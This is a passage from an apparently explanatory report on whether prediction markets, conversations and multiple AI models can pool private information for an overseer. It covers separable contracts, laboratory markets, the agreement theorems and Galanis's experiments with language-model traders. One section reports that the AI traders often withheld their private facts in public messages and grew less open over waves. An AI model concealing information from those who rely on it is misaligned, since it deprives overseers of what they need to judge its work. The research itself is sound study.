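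It can be hard to tell whether a contract is separable without knowing who knows what. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, find that only two kinds of contract are separable however the information is divided. The first pays one amount in a single state of the world and another amount in all the rest, as "both are type A" does. The second pays its highest amount in one state, its lowest in another, and something in between in all the rest.

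If a contract pays a different amount in every state and traders can buy extra information cheaply enough, the price converges to the true value however the initial knowledge is divided. The matching contract belongs to a class for which convergence can fail at any information cost above zero. Suppose a match is 99.9% likely and types A and B are equally common, so Ann and Ben both forecast 99.9% whatever they saw. Finding out for certain would earn either of them only about 0.008 on average. If an inspection costs more than that, neither will pay for one, and the rare mismatch will go unnoticed.

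### When traders rush and when they wait

Ostrovsky's theorem doesn't cover how soon traders reveal their information, which depends on whether their signals are substitutes or complements. The table shows what a trader earns on average by revealing a signal before or after the other trader reveals theirs.

| Contract | Revealing first | Revealing second |
|---|---|---|
| The machine is faulty (two 70% sensors) | 0.082 | 0.069 |
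| Both connectors are type A | 0.216 | 0.347 |
| The connectors match (60% chance of type A in each place) | 0.019 | 0.673 |

The sensor owners want to go first, because each reading is worth less once the other is public, but Ann and Ben would both rather go second. Suppose Ann trades, then Ben, then Ann again, on the contract that pays if both are type A. If Ann reveals her type on her first turn, she earns 0.216 and Ben takes the rest. If she leaves the price at 25%, Ben reveals his type on his only turn, and Ann then uses her own to earn 0.347. In the matching market with 60% odds, the second trader earns about 35 times as much as the first. So with uneven odds the price can reflect what the traders know, but they have almost no reason to reveal it by trading.

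Chen and Waggoner prove a general version. If signals are substitutes under the market's scoring rule, in every equilibrium each trader reveals everything before the next one arrives. If they are complements, traders hold back until those ahead of them have had their last turn. The theorems use strong definitions of substitutes and complements that also cover revealing only part of a signal. They also assume that different combinations of signals never lead to the same forecast, so traders can infer each other's information from the price. The connector contracts violate this assumption, since two type As and two type Bs both make a match certain, but the table still shows the incentive to wait. With exactly even odds, waiting doesn't help either, because traders would never learn anything from the price.

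Traders can delay as long as possible even though, as Ostrovsky proves, the price of a separable contract always gets to the right value. In a market with a fixed number of turns, everyone is honest on their last turn, so the information comes out late. Ostrovsky's market has no last turn. He cites a result by Stanko Dimitrov and Rahul Sami for independent signals, which are complements under the logarithmic rule. They show that typically no equilibrium in such a market is sure to remove all uncertainty after any finite number of trades. The price can get closer and closer to the truth without a guarantee of reaching it by any given trade, so an overseer who has to decide before the market closes may get little from it.

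The operator can push traders to act sooner by paying less for later trades. Ostrovsky notes that if payments shrink fast enough from one turn to the next, traders behave almost honestly at each turn. But this doesn't help with the matching contract at even odds, where honest forecasts reveal nothing.

### Can a different scoring rule help?

Whether signals are substitutes depends partly on how the market scores forecasts. Signals that are independent given the answer are always substitutes under the logarithmic rule, but they can be complements under squared error. In Chen and Waggoner's example, the answer is 90% likely to be yes, and two signals are each right 80% of the time. One signal pointing to no still leaves yes more likely, but two make no more likely, so each signal is worth more once the other is known.

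This suggests choosing the rule to suit the signals. Anunrojwong (2018), in *Structure and Design of Informational Substitutes*, shows that finding a rule that makes given signals substitutes is a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem that computers can solve efficiently if it isn't too large. For some signals no such rule exists, because they are complements in every decision problem. Anunrojwong calls these universal complements and proves that they are exactly the variants of exclusive-or, the function that is 1 when two bits differ. The matching contract is the negation of exclusive-or. With more than two bits, the variants depend on whether the number of 1s is odd or even. The proof assumes that every signal matters and every combination of signals is possible.

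So no choice of scoring rule can make Ann and Ben's facts substitutes, and an operator can't guarantee early trading in a matching market by changing the scoring rule alone. Anunrojwong's conclusion that these markets have the worst possible equilibria whatever their design is slightly too strong. The characterization treats each signal as a whole, while Chen and Waggoner's theorem on waiting also covers traders who reveal part of a signal. Anunrojwong's own thesis shows that no informative signals are universal complements once partial revelation is allowed.

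### Adding contracts on the components

The operator can instead change what people trade. *Designing Informative Securities* (Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan, 2012) gives the example of a presidential candidate. A voter in Iowa knows whether the candidate will win that state's caucus. An analyst in Washington knows whether the election result will match the caucus result or reverse it. With even odds, each puts the candidate's chance of election at 50%, so the price of a contract on the election stays there. If the operator adds a contract on the Iowa caucus, the voter can trade on it, and the analyst can then use its price to trade on the election.

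The same method works for the connectors. Suppose both are type A, and the operator adds a contract that pays if type A was ordered.

| | Price of "type A was ordered" | Price of "the connectors match" |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | 50% | 50% |
| After Ann | 100% | 50% |
| After Ben | 100% | 100% |

Ann earns 0.693 on the new contract, and Ben earns 0.693 on the old one. The operator may not care what type was ordered, but paying for that information makes the other half of the information useful. The two contracts are separable together, although the matching contract alone is not, so they also work at even odds.

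Adding a third contract on the delivered type would make things worse, because both traders would want to wait again. Whoever revealed a type first would earn 0.693, and the other could then earn 0.693 on the remaining type and another 0.693 on the match. With only the order contract, Ann gains nothing by waiting, because Ben has nothing to trade on until she moves.

An operator who doesn't know who holds which fact could split the question differently, into one contract on "both are type A" and another on "both are type B". Each pays in only one state, so each is separable however the facts are divided, and the two prices add up to the chance of a match. But the number of states doubles with every extra fact, and Chen and colleagues prove that a market which must work for every possible division of knowledge can need almost half as many independent contracts as there are states. Finding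 out whether an even number of twenty yes-or-no facts are true would take at least 524,287 contracts in such a market.

At the other extreme, if the operator knows exactly what kind of signal each trader gets, a single contract is enough. For the connectors, it could pay $10 if type A was ordered plus $1 if type A was delivered. It would then be worth $11, $10, $1 or $0, and the final price would show both types. Chen and colleagues expect traders to find such contracts unnatural. The operator could instead choose from a list of ordinary contracts, but finding the smallest selection that works is NP-hard, so large cases may take impractically long to solve.

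All these repairs require someone to know which components matter. That is easy for the connectors, but before Swanson nobody had a reason to open a market on whether fish oil makes blood less viscous.

Someone also has to settle each added contract. The prospect of profit will lead traders to reveal the ordered type only if they expect the operator to find out later what was ordered and pay accordingly. The operator can easily check an order form, but it is much harder to settle a contract on whether an AI agent had noticed a fault in some code, or on what a customer meant by an ambiguous request. If the operator can never check, the contract gives traders no reason to be honest.

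## How well do human and AI traders pool private information?

The theorems on separable contracts assume that traders reason perfectly and can count on everyone else to do the same. To see how close real traders come to this ideal, economists give traders in a laboratory market separate pieces of information. The economists know what all the pieces imply together, so they can check whether the market price reflects that combined information. Galanis (2026) ran the same kind of test on language models in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*.

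### Laboratory markets with people

Plott and Sunder (1988), in *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*, tested three market designs. People traded in a double auction, where anyone can post an offer to buy or sell and anyone can accept it. If traders learned everything they could from prices, all three designs should have pooled the information equally well, but only two did. One of these had a separate contract for each possible state of the world, and the other had a single contract that was worth the same to everyone. The third design also had a single contract, but it paid different traders different amounts, and its prices reflected very little of the pooled information. One likely reason is that a high bid could mean either that the bidder had good news or that the contract paid that bidder more.

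Even the two successes may not be reliable. Corgnet, Deck and colleagues failed to replicate them in *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* They conclude that under the original conditions, a model in which traders use only their own information probably describes the prices better. The same team's direct replication, *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, also failed to reproduce the strong evidence of 1988. Markets did pool information consistently in a new design that combined features of the original ones, but the team calls such pooling "fragile".

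In a broader analysis that Galanis cites, Page and Siemroth (2021) examined 664 experimental markets from five studies and found that prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half of the private information. An overseer who relied on such prices would therefore miss most of what traders knew privately.

Prediction markets outside the laboratory can forecast well without combining facts held by different traders. Bossaerts and colleagues (2024) found that a small minority of informed traders earned the profits in the markets they studied, and that markets with such traders forecast better than those without them. This is closer to finding a lone expert than to pooling knowledge. Errors in prices can also persist. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) randomly shifted prices in 817 prediction markets and could still detect the effect after 60 days.

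### Markets against polls

Healy, Ledyard and colleagues (2008), in *Prediction Market Alternatives for Complex Environments*, asked whether small groups would do better with a procedure other than a prediction market. They put Caltech students in groups of three. In the simple setting, the experimenters secretly picked one of two coins, one that came up heads 20% of the time and one that did so 40% of the time. Each student privately saw two to four flips of the chosen coin, and the group had to forecast the next one. In the complex setting, three coins lay in an unknown order, and the group had to forecast all three results together, which gave eight possible outcomes.

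The students tried four procedures: the double auction, the market scoring rule, pari-mutuel betting and an iterated poll. In pari-mutuel betting, as at a racetrack, the winners share the pool. In the poll, everyone stated a forecast, saw the group's average and tried again, for five rounds. They all then received the same payment, based on the accuracy of the final average. The table shows the average distance between the group's final forecast and the pooled forecast (lower is better).

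| Procedure | Two outcomes | Eight outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Double auction | 0.262 | 0.696 |
| Pari-mutuel betting | 0.295 | 0.605 |
| Market scoring rule | 0.419 | 0.527 |
| Iterated poll | 0.266 | 0.418 |

With two outcomes, the auction and the poll did about equally well. With eight, the poll clearly beat the auction and the pari-mutuel market, though its lead over the scoring rule could be due to chance. The published version, *Prediction Markets* (2010), also reports that polls beat auctions when the information is complex. But no procedure did well with eight outcomes. The poll beat a forecast based only on the coins' known odds in 31% of the periods, and the auction never did.

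Healy and colleagues suggest several reasons for the poll's advantage. The poll paid everyone for the same average, so nobody gained by misleading the others. They counted three people in the poll who first moved away from the correct forecast and later toward it, compared with 14 in the auction. Averaging also limited the damage one confused person could do, whereas under the scoring rule the last trader alone sets the final forecast. The auction's traders had to watch eight contracts at once. They made almost half their trades in the two most active ones and missed easy profits as a result. Three tails had a 32% chance whatever the order of the coins, yet the auction's price for that outcome was less accurate than any other procedure's forecast.

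The students' flips were repeated readings of the same coins, so the experiment didn't test facts that are useless alone. A poll on whether the connectors match would return 50% in every round. A poll could reveal the answer if it asked for a probability for each of the four combinations, as the eight-outcome poll did for each of its outcomes. If both connectors are type A, Ann would give AA and AB 50% each, and Ben would give AA and BA 50% each. After seeing the average, each could work out the other's forecast and would know that the answer is AA.

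### Four contracts for AI traders

Galanis had language models trade in a market with a logarithmic scoring rule. The contract concerned a company's profits, which depended on three facts: whether sales in countries A, B and C would each exceed one million. Each fact was equally likely to be true or false. Three traders took turns in a fixed order, and all of them knew the rules and which facts each trader had seen. The four versions of the experiment differed in how hard it was to infer the other traders' facts. The last column shows what the price would be after each trader's first turn if everyone were honest and reasoned perfectly.

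| Version | Each trader knows | The contract pays if | Actual facts | Ideal prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | one fact | at least two are true | all true | 75%, 100%, 100% |
| Medium | one fact | all three are true | A and B true, C false | 25%, 50%, 0% |
| Hard | one fact | all three are true | all true | 25%, 50%, 100% |
| Very Hard | two facts | exactly two are true | all true | 50%, 50%, 0% |

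In the Easy version, the second trader only has to infer the first trader's fact from the price. The Hard version is a three-person form of the contract on whether both connectors are type A, and the third trader has to infer both of the other facts. The Medium version uses the same contract, but the third trader knows that C is false, which is enough to know that the contract is worthless. Because that trader also always trades last, a correct final price is weak evidence that the traders pooled any information.

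In the Very Hard version, each trader knows every fact except one. The first trader sees that B and C are true, so the contract pays only if A is false, and the right price is 50%. Everyone can tell from this price that at least one of B and C is true, because the first trader would have moved the price to zero if both were false. The second trader sees that A and C are true and also settles on 50%.

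The third trader sees that A and B are true and has to work out whether C is true. If C were false, the second trader would have seen that, concluded from the first trade that B must be true, and moved the price to 100%, because exactly two facts would be true. The second trader left the price at 50%, so C must be true, which makes all three facts true and the contract worthless.

This is a version of the "dirty faces" puzzle, which Galanis tells with hats. Three girls wear red hats, and each sees the other two hats but not her own. A teacher announces that at least one hat is red. The first girl says she doesn't know her own color, and so does the second. The third works out from their answers that hers is red. An unchanged price in the market is informative in the same way as "I don't know", because the second trader would have moved the price if C had been false.

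All four contracts are separable, so ideal traders would eventually reach the right price in each version, and honest ones would need only one turn each. When a market failed, the failure was therefore caused by how the traders reasoned about one another or how they turned their beliefs into trades, not by the contract.

### How the AI markets did

The first wave, in January 2026, used eight models, from small open-weight ones such as Gemma 3 to GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They played in twelve teams of three. Eight teams had three copies of one model, and four were mixed. The prompts listed how far various trades would move the price, to make the arithmetic easier. There were 1,772 markets in all.

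The median price of the correct outcome was close to 1 in the Easy and Medium versions, 0.73 in the Hard one and 0.5 in the Very Hard one. The averages were much worse, because some markets ended with the correct outcome priced near 0. In the Very Hard version, 30% of the final prices were more than 0.9 away from the correct value.

Some of the correct prices may also be partly due to luck. In an Easy market whose transcript Galanis published, the first trader correctly put the chance of a yes at 75%, then planned a purchase that would push the price to about 99.5%, which it described as "still below my true belief". The mistake did no harm because the answer was yes. Each version always used the same combination of facts, so a tendency to overbid would look like skill in the Easy and Hard versions, where the answer was yes, and like failure in the other two. Teams of weaker models ended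 up near 75% in both the Hard and Very Hard versions, although the contract was worth $1 in the Hard version and nothing in the Very Hard one.

People also have trouble with this kind of reasoning. Galanis points to a laboratory study of the dirty faces game by Weber (2001), in which almost everyone behaved as the theory predicts in the simplest case, but far fewer did when the puzzle required more steps of reasoning. Kneeland (2015) estimated that 93% of people act rationally in a related game, but that only 44% also rely on two layers of belief about other people's rationality, and 22% on three. Galanis concludes that the models' limit is close to the human one. The comparison is rough, since no people traded in these four markets.

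Another possible explanation for some of the failures is that the third trader distrusted the earlier trades. A trade is informative only if the trader acted sensibly, and the 99.5% purchase shows that some didn't. A third trader who suspected such mistakes could reasonably infer nothing from the earlier prices and stay at 50%. The final price would be the same if the trader couldn't follow the argument.

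### What changed the results

More capable teams did better on average. Galanis ranked the models by a general capability index, on which the teams' averages ran from 7 to 46. Moving from the bottom to the top of this range cut the average logarithmic loss by about 8.6, on a scale that ran up to 34.5. But capability had no clear effect on the median market. The stronger teams did better mainly by avoiding extreme errors. Individual traders earned more if they were more capable, but less if their teammates were more capable.

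Longer markets were no more accurate, even when each trader had three turns instead of one. Telling traders to maximize their profit over the whole market, rather than only on the current turn, also made no clear difference. The opening price had no detectable effect on average. In a second wave of 1,728 markets, the prompts summarized the first wave's results, including which trading position earned the most, but accuracy still did not improve.

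The most surprising of these results is that markets with public messages were no more accurate than markets without them, though the experiment was large enough to detect a fairly small effect on the average loss. Ideal traders wouldn't need messages, but models that can't infer a fact from a price should benefit if someone states it. In the Hard version, three messages saying "my fact is true" would have settled the question.

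One reason may be that the traders often kept their facts to themselves. Their public messages averaged 40 words, against 83.5 for the private reasoning they recorded at the same time. Message length alone is weak evidence of withholding, so Galanis had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each public message revealed the trader's fact, withheld it or misstated it. Traders were less open in the three harder versions than in the Easy one. They also became less open after reading the first wave's results, which included the finding that messages made no difference to accuracy.

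Because the facts are complements, traders can profit by withholding their facts until others have revealed theirs, as with the contract on two type As. If the Easy contract opens at 50% and the traders are honest, the first fact to come out earns its owner 0.131 on average, the second 0.216 and the third 0.347.

The models became more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9, which doesn't match how a profit-seeking planner would behave. Secrecy earns traders nothing once they have made their last trade. In a six-round market, the first trader's last turn is round 4 and the second trader's is round 5, yet neither became much more open at that point. Openness also rose in round 6 of nine-round markets, where the third trader still had a turn to come. Galanis takes this as evidence that the models did not plan ahead and may have reacted to the numbers of the rounds in which some markets ended. However, those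 rounds always belonged to the third trader, so the pattern could also come from that trader's position.

### Stronger models

In April 2026 Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then among the most capable models. The table compares them with all twelve teams from January.

| Version | Wave | Within 10 points of the truth | Within 10 points of 50% | More than 90 points from the truth |
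|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | January | 68.5% | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| Easy | April | 80.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Medium | January | 69.3% | 4.6% | 15.2% |
| Medium | April | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Hard | January | 44.0% | 8.3% | 26.4% |
| Hard | April | 51.4% | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Very Hard | January | 18.7% | 37.6% | 30.3% |
| Very Hard | April | 16.7% | 66.0% | 10.4% |

The perfect score in the Medium version shows that these models reliably acted on a decisive fact when they had one. The improvement in the Hard version is small enough to be due to chance. In the Very Hard version, the April models found the right price no more often than the January ones, but were confidently wrong far less often. Two thirds of their markets ended near 50%, which is what a trader who sees two true facts would forecast after learning nothing from the earlier trades. For an overseer, a price near 50% is safer than a confident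 error but no more informative.

Language models do better in markets where they don't have to infer one another's facts. Galanis cites Henning and colleagues (2025), who found that models kept an asset's price near its fundamental value in a type of experiment where people consistently produce bubbles. Questions that take a long time to settle may not be a serious obstacle. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, simulated markets with language models as traders and lengthened the time to settlement from four days to two years. The longer wait biased prices by only 0.72 percentage points. It discouraged trading, but paying interest on positions raised the share of wealth that traders put into the market from 17% to 62%.

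The September 2026 revision of the Galanis paper includes no models newer than those of April. The Very Hard version takes only a few steps of deduction, and later models may well solve it. Better reasoning would not help with the matching contract at even odds, because its price stays at 50% even when honest traders reason perfectly.

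## If informed parties talk until they agree, have they pooled what they know?

Ann and Ben can also learn from each other without a market, by sharing their forecasts and revising them in response until they match. If both are honest and reason perfectly, they will always end up agreeing. But the forecast they agree on may be no better than a guess, even when they could have worked out the answer by pooling what they know.

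### Why the conversation ends in agreement

The theory starts with Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), which proves that if two people have the same prior and their forecasts of an event are common knowledge (each knows them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on), the forecasts must be equal. This is true even if the forecasts are based on quite different information.

This is because Ann's forecast is the same number p in every situation that the common knowledge leaves open, so the event has probability p across all those situations taken together. By the same reasoning, that probability is also Ben's forecast q. The situations and the prior are the same for both, so p = q. This argument fixes only the average over the situations. It doesn't show that Ann or Ben can tell them apart.

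Stating a forecast doesn't immediately make it common knowledge in this sense, because hearing one person's forecast can change the other's. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis therefore studied a conversation in which two people take turns stating their current forecasts, in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982). They proved that if there are finitely many possible situations, the forecasts eventually stop changing and are then equal.

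Suppose a part comes from one of nine equally likely batches, and batches 3 and 4 are faulty. Ann's record narrows the batch to 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, and Ben's narrows it to 1–4, 5–8 or 9. Each knows the three groups in the other's record but not which one it shows. If the part comes from batch 1, they talk as follows.

| Speaker | Chance that the part is faulty | What this rules out | Batches left |
|---|---|---|---|
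| Ann | 1/3 | 7–9, for which she would have said 0 | 1–6 |
| Ben | 1/2 | 5 and 6, for which he would have said 0 | 1–4 |
| Ann | 1/3 | 4, for which she would now be certain of a fault | 1–3 |
| Ben | 1/3 | nothing more | 1–3 |

The two records together narrow the batch down to 1–3, so the pooled forecast is also one third. Ann's second statement repeats her first, but it changes Ben's mind because by then she would have said something else if the batch had been 4. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that two people can repeat conflicting forecasts for any number of turns before suddenly agreeing.

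### Agreeing on 50%

With the connectors at even odds, Ann says 50%, Ben says 50%, and the conversation ends. Aumann's theorem holds, since the forecasts are equal and both people knew in advance what they would be. But if Ann and Ben pooled what they know, their forecast would be 0% or 100%. Kong and Schoenebeck use an equivalent example with two coin flips in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) and call the result a false consensus.

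Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis knew that people can agree without reaching the pooled forecast, but they regarded such cases as rare. They prove that if the probabilities are chosen at random, a single exchange of forecasts is enough to reach it with probability 1. One would expect this because randomly chosen probabilities almost never produce exact ties between forecasts. In the connectors example, Ben can tell Ann's type from her exact forecast when the odds are uneven. However, the result depends on exact forecasts and a listener who knows how they arose. If the odds are nearly even, rounding the forecasts brings back the false consensus.

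### How long agreement takes

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), asked whether honest people might fail to agree simply because the conversation would take too long. He proved that two people with the same prior need at most

1/(δε²)

messages before their forecasts are within ε of each other, except with probability δ. To get within 25 percentage points with a probability of at least 75%, they need no more than 64 messages. To get within 10 points with a probability of 90%, they need no more than 1,000. The limit doesn't depend on how much either person knows. A limit of the same form, with a larger constant, holds if they say only whether their forecast is well above, well below or close to that of an outsider who has heard the whole conversation.

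The proof uses the average squared forecast, which rises by exactly as much as the expected squared error falls. If Ben hears Ann's forecast and his own still differs from it by more than ε with probability at least δ, his must contain information that hers lacked, and the average squared forecast is more than δε² higher for him than for her. This average can't exceed 1, so at most 1/(δε²) such steps can occur. Disagreement between perfect reasoners therefore always comes with a gain in accuracy. With the connectors, Ann and Ben never disagree, so their forecasts never improve.

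Aaronson points out that this hardly resembles ordinary argument. If Ben says 5% and Ann replies 90%, she should expect him to move, on average, to 90%. Perfect reasoning also takes a lot of computation, since the number of possible situations doubles with every yes-or-no fact. Aaronson describes how people with limited computing power could imitate it, but the time needed grows exponentially with 1/ε⁶, and he says the procedure isn't practical.

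### When agreement is accurate

Kong and Schoenebeck prove that there is no false consensus if the participants' signals are independent given the answer. They measure a signal's value by how much it would reduce uncertainty about the answer, given everything said so far. Under this independence condition, the value of all the signals together is at most the sum of their separate values. So if each of n participants has at most ε of useful information left, the group has at most nε left.

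The two 70% sensors meet this condition because their errors are independent. The connector facts fail it because, although they are independent at first, anyone who learns that the connectors match can work out one type from the other. Each fact is worth nothing alone, but together they are worth ln 2, so the separate values don't limit the joint value. The condition also excludes some harmless cases, such as two people who have read the same unreliable report.

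*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) allows such overlap. Its condition, rectangle substitutes, requires the signals to be substitutes at every stage a conversation could reach. At any stage, what Ann and Ben have said leaves one set of possible signals for her and another for him. For every such pair of sets, Ann's signal must reduce the squared error at least as much for someone who doesn't know Ben's signal as for someone who does. Two copies of the same report meet this condition, because the second copy never adds anything. The connectors fail it before anyone speaks, because Ann's fact helps only someone who knows Ben's.

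Experts can agree without pooling what they know even if their signals are substitutes before the conversation starts. In Neyman and Roughgarden's coin example, the signals barely qualify as substitutes on average. The experts always agree, but when the coin lands tails, each holds half of a connector-style pair and they agree on 50%. The rectangle substitutes condition excludes this case because the signals that tails can produce are not substitutes among themselves.

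Under rectangle substitutes, if a quarter of the average squared difference between the two forecasts is at most ε, each forecast's average squared distance from the pooled forecast is at most 10ε^(1/3). This bound is numerically weak, since the distance can't exceed 0.25 anyway and the bound falls below that only when the forecasts typically differ by less than about 0.8 percentage points. The more useful result is that if the forecasts agree exactly, both equal the pooled forecast. If the rectangle substitutes condition fails by at most δ on average, the bound rises only by δ. Frongillo and colleagues compare the theorem to Ostrovsky's result on market prices, where a separable contract plays a role similar to that of rectangle substitutes.

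### Learning to agree without a shared prior

All of these results assume that both people know the same correct prior and update it perfectly. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) needs neither assumption. It considers two parties, such as a doctor who notices a patient's mood and manner and a model trained on a lot of medical data, who face a long series of cases. For each case, they take turns predicting the outcome for K rounds, then learn the actual outcome. They never share their features, the data each has about the case. The argument has five steps.

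1. Each party learns to make predictions that its own features couldn't have improved, given the other's last message. Take all the cases in which the model said about 70% and the doctor then said 60%. No rule in the doctor's class of prediction rules, applied to what the doctor saw, should have done better on those cases than always saying 60%. Collina and colleagues call the shortfall "conversation swap regret" and show how to keep it low with ordinary learning algorithms.
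2. Parties who learn in this way soon agree on most cases. In at least one round, the share of cases in which the new prediction differs from the other party's last one by ε or more is at most 1/(2Kε²), plus a term for imperfect learning. With 500 rounds and an ε of 10 percentage points, the first term is 10%.
3. In that round, the two parties' predictions are nearly the same, so neither party can improve them much. Among all the cases that received 60%, neither the doctor's rules nor the model's do noticeably better than always saying 60%.
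4. If the weak-learning condition below holds, a rule that used both parties' features couldn't do much better on those cases either.
5. Later rounds can't make the predictions much worse, so the result also holds for the final ones.

Let H_A and H_B be the classes of rules that use only Ann's features x_A or only Ben's features x_B, and let H_J be a class of rules that use both. The outcome is y, and c is a constant prediction. The weak-learning condition requires the following for every possible distribution of cases and every γ above zero. If

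min over c of E[(c − y)²] − min over h in H_J of E[(h(x_A, x_B) − y)²] ≥ γ,

then some h in H_A or H_B, applied to that party's own features, satisfies

min over c of E[(c − y)²] − E[(h − y)²] ≥ w(γ).

Here w is a fixed, strictly increasing function that may be much smaller than γ. In words, whenever the combined features would help, at least one party's own features must help a little.

The connectors violate this condition if H_J contains the rule "say 1 if the types match and 0 if they don't". The best constant prediction is 50%, with an expected squared error of 0.25, and the joint rule has no error, so γ is 0.25. But no rule that uses only Ann's type or only Ben's predicts better than a constant 50%, so the gain from either party's own features is zero, while w(0.25) must be positive. Collina and colleagues mention this example themselves.

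### What the best linear predictor misses

Collina and colleagues prove that linear rules of limited size satisfy the condition. Their protocol therefore does about as well, in the long run, as the best linear predictor that sees both parties' features. This guarantee also covers the connectors, but there it is worthless. Write type A as 1 and type B as 0. A linear predictor has the form

a + b·x_A + c·x_B.

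At even odds neither type is correlated with a match, so the best linear predictor has b = c = 0 and a = 1/2. It always gives a 50% chance of a match, and Ann and Ben do equally well by also predicting 50%. The correct rule, 1 − x_A − x_B + 2x_A·x_B, is not linear because its last term multiplies the two types together.

The guarantee extends to other rules that add something computed from Ann's features to something computed from Ben's, so it covers some complements. Suppose Ben reads a gauge that shows 1 if a machine is faulty and 0 if it is sound, but hot weather adds 1 to the reading. Ann knows only whether the day was hot. Faults and hot days are independent, and each has a 50% chance. Ann's fact is worthless alone, but subtracting 1 from Ben's reading on hot days always gives the right answer.

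Ann and Ben can find out whether the machine is faulty by talking. If the gauge shows 1, they both start at 50%. Ben would have said 0% or 100% for any other reading, so Ann can tell that he saw a 1. If the day was hot, she now knows that the machine is sound, and if the day was cool, she knows that it is faulty. No formula for combining their opening forecasts could distinguish these two cases, because both forecasts are 50% in each. Collina and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that interaction is sometimes necessary even when all the best predictors are linear.

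The examples so far compare as follows.

| What the two parties hold | Independent given the answer? | Rectangle substitutes? | Does exchanging exact forecasts reach the pooled forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two 70% sensors | yes | yes | yes |
| Two copies of one unreliable report | no | yes | yes |
| The gauge and the weather | no | no | yes |
| The connectors at even odds | no | no | no |

So people can pool some complementary facts by talking, as long as at least one person's forecast reveals something at each stage until they have pooled everything useful. Ann can infer what the gauge shows from Ben's forecast of 50%, whereas in the connector example he would forecast 50% whatever he saw.

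Two further lower bounds show that Collina and colleagues' assumptions would be hard to weaken. The first shows that whenever three classes of rules fail the weak-learning condition, there are situations in which neither party can improve the predictions but a joint rule could. The second shows that, even with linear rules, each party must be unable to improve its predictions within each group of cases that received the same prediction, not just on average over all cases.

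### What the newer theory gains

The parties in *Collaborative Prediction* don't need a common prior, and the guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the cases. The computation is feasible whenever each party can learn efficiently from its own features, and the length of the messages doesn't depend on how much data they are based on. Neither party has to understand the other's features, so a person and a model could use the protocol together. In a version for more complicated outcomes, the parties exchange recommended actions instead of predictions.

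In return, the parties need many cases and have to learn the outcome of each one. That may suit a hospital that makes the same kind of diagnosis every day, but it suits an overseer less well who wants to know whether one program change caused an outage and may never find out for certain. Collina and colleagues extend the result to a single case, but only for perfect reasoners with a shared prior. In that setting, with linear rules, their bound on the shortfall from the best linear predictor shrinks in proportion to K^(−1/6), where K is the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes 64 times as many rounds. The protocol also assumes that the parties are honest, and Collina and colleagues leave practical tests to future work.

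Later papers extend the approach to networks. In *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (2025), each agent learns once and passes its predictions to others, instead of taking part in a long exchange. *Optimal Rates for Agentic Networked Information Aggregation* (2026) compares such networks with the best linear predictor that sees every feature. A network could therefore match that predictor and still give a 50% prediction about the connectors.

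### Choosing a better message

Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, ask what parties with a common goal should tell each other if agreement isn't the aim. They first show that parties can agree and still usually be wrong. Suppose Ann and Ben each hold a random digit and have to name the last digit of the sum. All ten answers are equally likely to each of them, whatever digit they hold. If a correct answer of 0 earns a slightly higher reward than any other correct answer, both recommend 0 at once and never change their minds. They are right one time in ten, although sharing their digits would make them right every time. If three people each hold a digit and must name two such sums, they get both right one time in a hundred.

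The parties can also agree early and later disagree. In another of their examples, Ann and Ben hold whole numbers from 1 to k that are either equal or one apart, and they are trying to work out which. In each round, each says only which answer seems more likely. Given the probabilities, someone whose number is at either end of the range says "equal" and everyone else says "different". If both say "different", they agree, but they have also ruled out both ends of the range, so they may disagree in the next round. With 1,000 numbers, it takes about 250 rounds on average before one of them is at the end of the remaining range. They could have settled the question with one bit each, by saying whether their numbers are odd or even.

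Bedaywi and colleagues prove that whenever the weak-learning condition holds, a short conversation can reach any accuracy target for which w is positive. The condition isn't necessary, since two bits settle the connector question, which violates it. They therefore assume only that some short and useful conversation exists, and give an efficient method for designing one. The method sorts each party's possible observations into a limited number of categories, chosen so that short conversations work about as well with the categories as with the original observations. Each party then reports its category. For the connectors, the natural categories are the two types.

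The method may use exponentially more bits than the shortest possible conversation. Bedaywi and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no efficient method that has to find perfect conversations can avoid this in general. Their method also requires the probability of every combination of observations and the value of each action given that combination. The conversation's designer therefore needs the kind of prior knowledge that Collina and colleagues did without.

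## How different is the knowledge of different language models?

The experiments above deliberately gave participants different facts, and the experiments with language models put those facts in the prompts. But models from different developers may also have learned different things in training, stored in their weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts). If so, an overseer could gain by consulting several models even when they all get the same prompt. The gain depends on how much the models' knowledge overlaps.

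### Shared mistakes

Models that knew very different things would tend to fail on different questions, and would often give different wrong answers when they failed on the same one. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% for random picks. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random picks. Models from the same company matched more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed.

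Some of this agreement may have little to do with what the models know. Models with quite different training can choose the same wrong option because it seems plausible, and if the answer key is wrong, good models will give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

Simple agreement is also a poor measure of similarity, because two accurate models agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure they call CAPA:

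CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

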